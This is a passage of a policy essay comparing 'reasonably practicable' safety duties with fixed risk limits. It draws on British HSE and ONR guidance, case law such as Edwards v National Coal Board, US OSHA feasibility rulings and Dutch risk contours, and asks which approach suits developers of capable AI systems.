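# Reasonably practicable safety and fixed risk limits: two ways to regulate dangerous technology, and which suits AI

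## How regulators decide what is safe enough

Chemical works, railways and nuclear reactors can kill people, and governments let them run on condition that their operators keep the danger down. Legislators set that condition in two main ways. A feasibility-indexed duty requires the operator to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so the level of safety depends on what the operator can achieve at a cost the law treats as reasonable. A fixed limit is a level of risk, exposure or hazard that the operator may not exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. British law uses both, and most of the terms here come from British regulators, who have explained at length how they apply them.

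The two kinds of rule can lead to different outcomes in the same case. Suppose a developer of a dangerous technology has taken every reasonable precaution, and the danger is still very high. If the law requires only reasonably practicable precautions, the developer has met its obligation, and that duty does not stop it from going ahead. If the law also sets a fixed limit on risk, and the danger is above it, the developer must stop or not start, whatever precautions it has taken.

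### Hazard, risk and tolerability

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE makes decisions, describes a hazard as a thing's inherent potential for harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. A flammable liquid is always a hazard, but the risk depends on how much of it there is, how the owner stores it and who is nearby. HSE accepts that people could disagree about whether the "true" hazard is the liquid or its storage. It prefers to start from the storage, because that points to things the owner can do, such as keeping less of the liquid or none at all, switching to a safer substance, or buying a better tank.

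Definitions of "risk" differ on whether they include the size of the harm. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE defined risk as both the chance of harm and its consequences, and pointed out that people who call a steeplechaser's jump risky often mean that a fall would be nasty, without having a view on how likely one is. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's stand-alone nuclear regulator since 2014, defines risk in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) as only the chance of the harm. The difference matters little when regulators put a number on a risk, because they nearly always specify the harm first (one death, say, or a hundred) and then estimate how often it will happen.

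ONR does not apply its risk framework to security. Security threats come from intelligent adversaries who plan, so their actions are harder to estimate numerically than many safety risks. ONR makes security decisions qualitatively, considering the state's current assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable possible targets are, and the harm an attack could do.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has put all its chosen safety measures in place. In the developer's case above, the residual risk is still very high.

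Regulators assess residual risk in two ways. The first is individual risk, the yearly chance that the activity kills a given exposed person. In 1992, HSE put the yearly risk of death at work at about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in relatively risky industries such as mining, and the risk of death by lightning at about 1 in 10 million. The "given person" is usually hypothetical. ONR, for instance, may imagine somebody who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site and whose habits bring the highest exposure to radiation. Regulators use a hypothetical person partly to prevent abuse. HSE observes that an employer could otherwise claim a low risk to each worker by dismissing and replacing people before any of them had spent long near the hazard.

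Societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people. It can be high where individual risk is low, because an accident that is very unlikely to affect any particular resident may still affect thousands at once. ONR sets a separate target for accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual. HSE places societal risk within a wider class called societal concerns. These tend to arise where people find it hard to judge the threat, where children or other vulnerable groups are exposed, or where some people bear the risk while others benefit. HSE also includes the damage a disaster would do to public trust in the institutions meant to prevent it. In 2001, its examples of hazards that raise societal concerns were nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification.

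The duty-holder is the person or organisation with a legal safety duty. HSE's current website describes the duty-holder as whoever creates the risk. An employer, a reactor operator or an AI developer could be a duty-holder under suitable laws.

The word "tolerable" came into British risk regulation through the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. In its 1992 document, HSE noted that the word was new in this setting and distinguished it from "acceptable". People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it stands, whereas people who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further when possible. A tolerable risk therefore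 carries continuing obligations to control and reduce it, which an acceptable risk largely does not.

The "people" in these definitions are society as a whole. HSE says explicitly that a risk can be tolerable even if some of those who bear it would refuse it given the choice. For example, people who live near a dam bear the danger, while much of the benefit goes to people further away. HSE wrote in 1992 that once society regulates a risk of this sort, the individuals who bear it no longer judge whether it is tolerable. This is one reason regulators need stated criteria.

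### Three criteria and what is wrong with each

In 2001, HSE drew on existing research to sort the criteria that health, safety and environmental regulators use into three "pure" types. Regulators use these types alone or combine them.

Fixed risk limits rest on an equity-based criterion, which holds that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually means setting a maximum level of risk to which no individual may be exposed. According to HSE, if the estimated risk is above that maximum and no further control measure can bring it down, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

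HSE reports a practical objection to caps on risk. Regulators who enforce a cap often have to base decisions on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality. Their procedures then systematically overestimate risks, which alarms the public unnecessarily or leads to safety measures that cost disproportionately much. Because the objection is to the risk estimates that regulators compare with the cap, better estimates could overcome it. But regulators can't apply a cap without estimating the risk, so the objection is strong in fields where estimates are poor.

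A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit, both in money. The regulator estimates what the measure would add (lives saved, years of life extended) and what it would cost net of any savings, then decides whether the benefit is enough to justify the cost. A regulator can favour safety by requiring some measures that cost more than the benefit they bring. British law does this under the reasonably practicable test, which requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

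HSE finds two faults with a utility-based criterion, which compares the costs and benefits of safety measures. The first is that it gives no weight to some people's view that certain hazards are morally unacceptable. The second, which bears directly on the developer's case, is that it puts no upper bound on risk. It weighs the cost of each measure against the risk that measure would remove, without considering how much risk would remain. Suppose a plant gives each of its neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year, and the only safety device still on the market is very expensive and would lower that chance only slightly. The device fails the test, so the owner need not buy it, and the neighbours still face a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. HSE's own view is that society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences would be too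 extreme to contemplate, however small the likelihood.

Under a technology-based criterion, the duty-holder has done enough when it uses state-of-the-art controls, which for HSE include managerial and organisational controls as well as technical ones. The criterion is attractive because an inspector can check for a known control without first working out the risk. HSE objects that regulators who follow it often ignore the balance between costs and benefits. It gives the example of a wooden furniture maker having to install the equipment that keeps a pharmaceutical factory clinically clean.

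A technology-based criterion also sets no upper limit on risk. HSE does not say this, but it follows from the definition. State-of-the-art controls on a new and poorly understood technology may be weak, yet a duty-holder who installs them all still meets the criterion. The utility-based and technology-based criteria both base their standard on what controls are available, the first taking cost into account and the second ignoring it. Only the equity-based criterion bases its standard on the position of the person at risk.

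HSE combined the three in a framework that sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The framework is still in use. HSE (2025) is reviewing the guidelines its inspectors follow on the reasonably practicable test, but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

### How much effort, and whether to go ahead

Deciding what is safe enough involves two questions that people often treat as one. The first is which precautions the duty-holder must take and when it may stop adding more. The second is whether the activity may take place at all. A company that says it has done everything it reasonably could has answered only the first question, though it may well sound as if it has answered both.

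Duties based on what is feasible set how much effort a duty-holder must make to reduce risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls these duties goal-based in its 2025 guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The law states them in qualitative terms, usually with some test of reasonableness, and lets the duty-holder choose its methods. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two reasons for writing duties this way. Nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty to be safe. Qualifying the duty also keeps the required precautions in proportion to the risk. These are good reasons to limit what the law demands of a duty-holder, but they do not show that the public should accept whatever risk remains.

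Under a fixed limit, a duty-holder who cannot get below the limit may not carry on the activity in that form. ONR gives a numerical limit on radiation dose as an example of a prescriptive duty, as opposed to a goal-based one. But some prescriptive duties only require a procedure, such as consulting a named party, and a duty-holder could follow every such procedure and still run an extremely dangerous plant.

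A fixed risk limit and a duty to take every reasonably practicable safety measure each cover cases the other misses. Suppose the law limits the yearly risk of death to the most exposed neighbour to 1 in 10,000. At one hypothetical plant, the owner has taken every reasonably practicable measure, but the risk is still 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The owner has met the duty, so without the limit the plant would stay open. At a second plant, the risk is 1 in a million, a hundredth of the limit, but the owner has left out a cheap valve that would halve it. The owner is in breach of the duty, because fitting the valve was reasonably practicable, but a regulator with only the limit to enforce could not make the owner fit it.

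Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that the legal duty to reduce risk is separate from whether the risk is tolerable. It says a risk can be unacceptable even when the duty-holder has met that duty, and broadly acceptable even when it has not. ONR had already stated in 2024 that reasonable practicability is a matter of law and that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. Tolerability is a policy that ONR uses to direct its attention and inform its decisions. A few limits, including the radiation dose limits for workers, have legal force of their own, but most of ONR's numerical risk targets are guidance for its inspectors.

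Under the British approach, the developer in the opening question has met its duty to reduce the risk, but that does not give it permission to proceed. HSE notes that a duty-holder needs HSE's consent before carrying out certain activities of societal concern, where poor management could put people at high risk. The first of the main tests for industrial risk that HSE listed in 1992 was whether a risk is so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse it altogether. The duty to reduce risk to the lowest practicable level applied only to risks that were not refused but were still too large to ignore.

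Different people answer the two questions, and they need different information. The duty-holder has to work out what more it could do and what that would cost. The regulator checks the result, and a court may make the final decision. None of them needs a very precise estimate of the total risk, as long as they know roughly what each further measure would achieve. The decision whether to go ahead does depend on the total risk, or at least on how bad the worst outcome could be. HSE did not think technical experts could make that decision alone. Large benefits and large burdens fall on different people, and in HSE's view the decision whether to run a major risk deliberately belongs to public discussion, representative institutions and the legal process.

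The reasonably practicable standard already covers AI to some extent. HSE (2026) noted at a January board meeting that existing law requires duty-holders to identify and manage the risks that AI brings into their workplaces. The choice of rule could matter much more for developers of the most capable systems, because all the practicable safeguards together might not reduce the risk to a level the public would tolerate. In that case, a developer that had adopted them all could still lawfully release its system under a reasonably practicable duty, but not under a fixed limit.

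## What "reasonably practicable" requires

The leading case on the words "reasonably practicable" is Edwards v National Coal Board, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Part of an underground travelling road in a coal mine had given way and killed a miner, and his widow sued the Board. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal-advice charity, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much. The court found for the widow because the Board had not shown that the cost of securing this road was out of proportion to the danger it posed.

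Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. An owner who does not take the precautions has met its duty only if there is a gross disproportion between the two, so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. It is not enough for the sacrifice to be somewhat larger than the benefit. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner may give to cost.

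The owner has to do this before any accident happens, according to a passage of the judgment that Bampton (2025) quotes in a talk to occupational hygienists. A death does not by itself prove that the precautions were inadequate, since even a small risk sometimes leads to harm.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, uses similar words. It requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). HSE applies the same tests to SFAIRP as to ALARP, and relies on Edwards for both.

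### Who has to prove it, and which costs count

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant took too little care. Under Edwards, the owner must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on the accused in a criminal prosecution. The duty-holder therefore loses if nobody knows whether a precaution was worth its cost.

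HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, illustrates gross disproportion with two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. For cases in between, ONR tells its inspectors to look for answers to two questions: what more could the duty-holder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do that?

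Duty-holders have an incentive to exaggerate the sacrifice, so the regulators limit what they may count. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, of training people to use it, and of any shutdown needed solely to fit it. It doesn't allow the extra cost of a deluxe version where a plain one would work. If an oil company stops pumping for a month to fit a safety device, the oil is still in the ground. The month's income is delayed rather than lost, so the company may count little more than the interest on it and any extra running costs. It must also deduct whatever the measure saves, such as lower repair bills.

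A safety measure can also create risk. HSE gives the example of a fan that clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them into the street. The employer has to subtract the added risk to passers-by from the benefit to its workers.

A duty-holder's ability to pay is irrelevant. HSE disregards both the firm's finances and the viability of the particular project, on the grounds that every firm should face the same standard. Otherwise, a firm close to bankruptcy could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich competitor. ONR takes the same position, but accepts that limited means can sometimes affect the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves, for instance when a duty-holder must choose which improvement to make first.

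This exclusion means the duty can end a project. Suppose a plant would earn its owner £2 million in total, and a £3 million containment system would be proportionate to the risk. The owner can't plead that the system would make the plant unprofitable. It must buy the system or give up the plant. But if no effective measure existed, the same plant would satisfy the duty, even though the risk would be the same.

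### Working out gross disproportion

Lord Justice Asquith did not say how large a disproportion had to be before it was gross, but regulators have since supplied rough numbers. Suppose 20 workers each face a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by a machine. A guard that lasts 25 years would cut this to 1 in 10,000. Over that time it would avert 20 × 1/10,000 × 25 = 0.05 expected deaths, or about one death across 20 such workplaces.

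To compare 0.05 of a death with a sum of money, analysts use the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the sum that official cost-benefit analysis assigns to averting one statistical death. The VPF values small changes in the risk of death rather than a particular person's life, as Moore and Bateman explain in a review for the British government. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to avert one expected death. At a VPF of £2 million, the guard is worth £100,000.

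In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer would buy the guard only if it cost less than the £100,000 benefit. Under the reasonably practicable test, the employer multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, the largest ratio of cost to benefit that is not grossly disproportionate. The usual factors come from the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. The employer would have to buy the guard at any price up to about £300,000. If the same reduction in risk protected members of the public, the limit would be about £200,000 where the risk was low and £1 million where it was high.

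HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. At this value, the guard is worth about £113,000, and with a factor of 3 the employer must spend up to about £340,000 on it.

Not all industries use the same numbers. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for companies that run hazardous pipelines, takes a VPF of about £2.5 million as a minimum and recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own. On those figures, preventing the same 0.05 of a death would justify spending £1.25 million. Most of the gap between £340,000 and £1.25 million comes from the choice of factor, and HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on choosing one and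 that it has no algorithm of its own. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, found in 2025 that its industry was testing reasonable practicability inconsistently, as one would expect without an agreed way to choose the factor.

The result also depends on discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that arise later. HSE caps the discount rate for future safety benefits at 1.5% a year, but requires duty-holders to discount future costs at 3.5% or more. The guard yields £4,000 of benefit a year (20 × 1/10,000 × £2 million). Over 25 years, that is worth about £83,000 today at 1.5%, but only about £66,000 at 3.5%. A duty-holder who discounted the benefits at 3.5% too would undervalue the guard by about a fifth.

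The biggest uncertainty is usually the probability of the accident. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Even with a factor of 10, which HSE thinks duty-holders are unlikely to exceed, the company might have to spend no more than about £93,000 to prevent the explosion. The figure is small for 20 lives because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the life of the plant. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000 a year, the same calculation would give £9.3 million.

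HSE therefore expects duty-holders to rerun the analysis with different inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a measure that fails the test by less than that might actually pass. HSE also says that cost-benefit analysis alone cannot show that a risk is ALARP, and ONR calls the test primarily qualitative. The numbers are most useful for ruling out the extremes.

Duty-holders can also go wrong by making the comparison one hazard at a time. In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement looked at safety arguments from several industries and found that owners commonly claim the risk from the whole system is ALARP because they have reduced the risk from each hazard to that level. The conclusion doesn't follow. A software-checking tool might cost too much to justify for one system but be worth buying for five. A measure against fire on a submarine might make drowning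 more likely. An owner might rely on the same operator to respond to several faults that could all occur at once.

### Good practice

Most duty-holders never do these calculations. They follow relevant good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. Whoever set the standard has already weighed the risk against the sacrifice, so a builder who follows it when putting up scaffolding need not do so again.

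Approved codes of practice carry the most weight. If an employer on trial has not followed the relevant part of a code, the court will convict unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Regulators' guidance ranks next, followed by national and international standards and guidance from industry bodies, and then by unwritten but well-established practice. Only the approved codes have special standing in law. ONR describes good practice as a concept of regulatory policy, and a duty-holder may do something else as long as the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

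HSE distinguishes good practice from both best practice and common practice. It warns its staff not to enforce a standard merely because a few careful employers have adopted it, since those employers may have chosen to do more than the law requires. It also says that a practice everyone in an industry follows may still not reduce risks far enough. An industry therefore can't lower its legal duty by agreeing to do little, at least where the regulator knows enough to disagree.

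Good practice changes as controls get cheaper and people learn more about the hazard. Owners have to compare old plants with current standards, but HSE accepts that fitting a new device to an old plant can cost far more than designing it into a new one. Two similar plants can therefore both satisfy the duty even though one is considerably more dangerous.

For a new technology there may be no good practice to follow. HSE tells duty-holders in that case to apply whatever existing practice fits, look for anything more they could do, and then compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. Where an accident could harm many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. This is sensible in cases like the chemical plant example, where an error in the probability could change the answer a hundredfold. But engineers need experience to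 know what sound engineering is, so the advice helps least with the newest technologies.

### Too weak or too strict?

The European Commission thought the British test too weak. The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety required employers to keep their workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". It let member states limit employers' responsibility only for events that were unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, or exceptional and unavoidable despite all due care. The Commission argued that the British test went beyond these exceptions, because an employer could escape responsibility for a foreseeable accident by showing that prevention would have cost too much.

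In Commission v United Kingdom (Case C-127/05), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the "reasonably practicable" qualification breached the directive. This was a fairly narrow win for the United Kingdom, because the court did not decide that employers ought to weigh safety against money. But the ruling let Britain keep the test while it was a member of the EU.

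More recent criticism in Britain has instead questioned the test's bias towards safety. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory noise that had damaged workers' hearing, Lord Mance doubted whether judges should have added "gross disproportion" to a statute that says only "reasonably practicable". His remarks did not displace the test, which HSE and ONR still apply. But if other judges adopted his view, the bias would shrink, and the employer in the example above might be able to refuse a guard that cost £250,000.

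The Prime Minister set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to review nuclear regulation. Its interim findings (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) reported that many in the industry blamed how people interpret "reasonably practicable" for a culture of risk aversion that added cost and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), called on the government, rather than individual regulators, to define a national standard for tolerable risk so that regulators would apply ALARP proportionately. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted the proposal that ministers issue statutory directions to regulators on how to interpret the principle. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects one of the recommendations to affect safety law well beyond the nuclear industry. The government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to finish the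 reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

The complaint about risk aversion is plausible. Duty-holders bear the burden of proof, nobody can say exactly where disproportion becomes gross, and managers face prosecution if they stop too soon, so some of them probably overspend. A clearer factor would help, even if it were no lower.

### Four meanings of "feasible"

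Laws elsewhere use words such as "feasible" or "achievable" in place of "reasonably practicable", and people often assume that these all mean much the same. They can mean at least four different things. Take a textile mill whose owner wants to reduce the dust that workers breathe:

- A measure is physically possible if no law of nature prevents it. The owner could, with enough effort, rebuild the mill so that no human ever entered it.
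- It is technically available if suppliers can build it with existing knowledge, as they could a powerful ventilation system.
- It is affordable to the industry if mills in general could pay for it and stay in business.
- It is proportionate if its cost is not too large for the illness it would prevent.

In Edwards, the court called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than physically possible, so the duty does not extend to every possible precaution. Some British statutes use "practicable" without "reasonably", which courts read as a stricter duty, close to requiring whatever is technically available regardless of expense. "Reasonably practicable" requires precautions that are proportionate to the risk, with a bias towards safety.

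An industry may be able to afford a disproportionate safety measure and unable to afford a proportionate one. A very profitable industry could easily spend £50 million on a filter that would prevent one mild illness, but the cost would be grossly disproportionate. A £1 million filter that would save ten lives is clearly proportionate, even if buying it would put most firms in a struggling industry out of business.

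In American law, limits on toxic substances at work depend on what industry can afford. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to set the standard that most adequately assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a whole working life of exposure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets the standards, took this to mean that it should limit carcinogens to the lowest exposure that technology allowed and the industry could survive.

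OSHA applied this policy to benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, and cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new standard in Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must find that existing exposure to a substance poses a significant risk before regulating it, and that it had not done so for benzene. He wrote that a safe workplace does not have to be risk-free. He suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from inhaling petrol vapour to be significant.

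The benzene decision left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. Textile companies argued that it did when they challenged a standard for cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. In American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Brennan, for the majority, took "feasible" in its dictionary sense of "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits in writing the statute, and had put workers' health above every other consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. The cotton dust standard met this test because OSHA had found that the industry as a whole could comply and stay profitable.

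Under these two decisions, OSHA must have evidence of a significant risk before it can act, and must then tighten the standard as far as the industry can bear. A British regulator who applied Edwards would stop when the cost of reducing the risk further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit, whether the industry was rich or poor.

### Is feasibility a good place to stop?

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two American law professors, criticized the affordability standard in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). An agency that uses it keeps tightening a rule until further tightening would close plants on a large scale. The stopping point depends on the industry's finances, so a profitable industry may have to spend heavily to remove a small risk, while an industry with thin margins may leave its workers in serious danger. The agency also gives costs almost no weight until they threaten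 widespread closures, and then lets them override everything else. Masur and Posner looked for a moral theory that would justify this and found none. They preferred cost-benefit analysis, and *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012) proposed that agencies count the harm of job losses directly in that analysis.

David Driesen, another law professor, had already defended the standard in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), based on who bears the harm. Without the rule, a small number of workers die or become seriously ill, while the cost of the rule is usually spread over many customers and shareholders who each lose a little. Driesen thinks it is fair to ask many people for small sacrifices to spare a few from a very large one. He thinks the agency should stop short of causing closures because the people who lose their jobs would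 also suffer a large, concentrated loss.

In *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), Driesen objected that when Masur and Posner describe too much or too little regulation, they assume that cost-benefit analysis identifies the right amount. It often can't, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people a rule would save.

Masur and Posner seem right that profitability is a poor guide to how much protection workers should get. Driesen's point about concentrated harm gives a reason to favour the workers, but it does not explain why workers facing the same danger should get less protection in a poor industry than in a rich one. A regulator could favour them in both industries by using a disproportion factor, as Britain does. His point about missing estimates is harder to answer. An agency can find out whether a ventilation system exists and whether mills can pay for it without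 knowing how many lives it would save. The British test depends much more on such estimates, and HSE's chemical plant example shows how much the result can change with them. Good practice partly makes up for missing estimates, but only where the industry has enough experience to have developed it.

### No ceiling on the risk that remains

HSE's objection that cost-benefit analysis puts no upper bound on risk applies equally to the affordability standard and the reasonably practicable test.

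This is easiest to see when the British test is written as a formula. Menon and colleagues offer one, which in slightly rearranged form runs as follows. Suppose a system has risk R and cost C. Its risk is ALARP if there is no alternative, with a lower risk R′ and a cost C′, that either costs less or satisfies

(C′ − C) ÷ (R − R′) < k

where k is the most that the duty-holder must spend for each unit of risk removed. The risk appears only in the difference R − R′. If no alternative meets the condition, the system passes, whether R is one in a million or one in ten.

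HSE lets the disproportion factor rise with the level of risk, which is the same as raising k when R is large. This makes the owner of a dangerous plant buy more precautions than the owner of a safer one. But a higher factor has no effect if there are no more precautions to buy.

A duty-holder might also be able to reduce the risk by choosing a different design, and HSE may reject a design that leaves the risk higher than necessary. But if the business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE says that, depending on the legal context, it could not stop the business from going ahead by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. They would be more common in an industry whose product was dangerous for the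 same reasons that it was useful.

OSHA's 2006 standard for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, shows how much risk can remain in practice. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at the new limit would still cause between 10 and 45 extra lung cancers for every 1,000 workers, at least ten times the level that Justice Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk. OSHA did not dispute that the remaining risk was significant. It set the limit no lower because it judged that a lower one would not be feasible across the affected industries.

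Britain's HSE says that a duty-holder cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. To apply that rule, inspectors need to know which risks are intolerable, and they cannot work that out from the reasonably practicable test.

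## What a fixed limit is, and the case for and against it

A risk limit is fixed if a duty-holder cannot excuse a breach by showing that compliance was too expensive or too difficult. The gross disproportion defence from Edwards does not apply, so the court decides only whether the duty-holder exceeded the limit.

A fixed limit requires that R ≤ L, where R is the residual risk and L is the limit. Unlike the reasonably practicable test, it does not include costs. A duty-holder whose risk is above the limit may be able to comply by moving the activity, shrinking it or switching to a safer process. If none of these works, the duty-holder must stop the activity.

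Whether a limit is "fixed" depends on which excuses the law accepts, not on how strict the limit is. A law that capped the yearly risk of death at 1 in 10 would set a fixed limit, though it would protect almost nobody. Legislators can still change a fixed limit, so it is fixed only for the duty-holder.

### Four forms of fixed limit

An absolute duty requires the duty-holder to achieve a particular result. Section 14(1) of Britain's Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of any machinery securely, unless its position or construction already made it as safe as a fence would. Mr Frost, who worked for the steelmaker John Summers & Sons, injured himself on a power-driven grinding wheel. A guard covered most of the wheel but left a gap so that a worker could hold metal against the stone. In John Summers & Sons v Frost (1955), the House of Lords held the company liable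 anyway. If the only way to comply with the Act was to make the machine unusable, the company could not lawfully use it. The company also blamed Frost for his injury, but LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* reports that this argument failed too.

The duty applied only to dangerous parts. Under the courts' test, according to the case note *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, a part was dangerous if people could reasonably anticipate danger from it "in the ordinary course of human affairs". An employer could therefore argue that a part was not dangerous, but not that it cost too much to fence. An employer could also break the duty without being careless. In *Hugh Wearing v Pirelli Ltd*, a later case about a tyre-making machine, the judges treated the ordinary duty of care as lower than the absolute duty, and found that the employer had not breached the lower one.

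A health-based standard limits exposure to a level that protects people's health, whatever it costs to reach that level. The US Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. When the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, business groups argued that it should have considered the cost. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in Whitman v American Trucking Associations (2001). Under the ruling, the EPA may consider only effects on health when it sets these standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*.

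The standard does not have to remove all risk, because "requisite" means neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. It also binds the states rather than individual factories. Each state must plan how to meet it. Cost plays no part in setting the standard, but a state may consider it when deciding which polluters should make the cuts.

A zero-tolerance ban prohibits something in any quantity. The Delaney clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, bars the Food and Drug Administration from approving a food additive if it causes cancer when people or animals eat it, however small the dose or the risk. In Les v Reilly (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the clause has no exception for negligible risks. Such bans become stricter as laboratories improve, because chemists can detect smaller traces of a substance. In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues from the clause to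 a health-based standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The EU's AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright.

A fixed risk limit is the highest probability of harm that the law allows. Dutch law sets a limit of one in a million a year for homes near plants that handle dangerous substances. The risk at any place is the yearly chance that a person who stayed there continuously, without protection, would die as a direct result of an accident at the plant. Analysts can calculate this risk for every point around the plant and draw a line on the map where it equals one in a million, and homes must be outside that line. A plant therefore can't expand if the line would take in existing homes, and a town can't approve new homes inside it. Because distance counts as a safety measure, the limit may force a plant to move without making an accident there less likely.

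The four forms require different evidence. An inspector enforcing the duty to fence has to recognise a dangerous machine and check the fence. An official who applies the Delaney clause needs to know whether a substance causes cancer, but not how often. The EPA has to work out how health changes with exposure. The Dutch cap requires the most evidence, because somebody must estimate the probability of a kind of accident that may never have happened.

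### The argument from fairness

Gregory Keating, an American law professor, defends laws that exclude costs in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) and, more philosophically, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argues against standard risk analysis on similar grounds in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Both hold that people who face a risk have claims that other people's gains cannot simply outweigh. The argument for a fixed limit runs roughly as follows:

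1. People are separate, so a benefit to one person does not make up for a harm to another.
2. Death and serious injury differ from other losses. They take away abilities that people need whatever their aims are, and nobody can give those abilities back afterwards.
3. Anyone who imposes a significant risk of death or serious injury on other people must therefore be able to justify it to each of them.
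4. Only a benefit of comparable importance can justify it. Higher output or profit is not comparable, however many people share in it.
5. So whoever runs the activity must bring the risk down to a level that is no longer significant, whatever that costs.

Keating accepts all five for some activities. Hansson accepts something close to the first three but does not conclude that there should be a numerical limit.

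#### Are people's gains and losses separate?

Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory to support the claim that people are separate. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause 10, so someone who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because it would be unfair to impose so much of the danger on one person.

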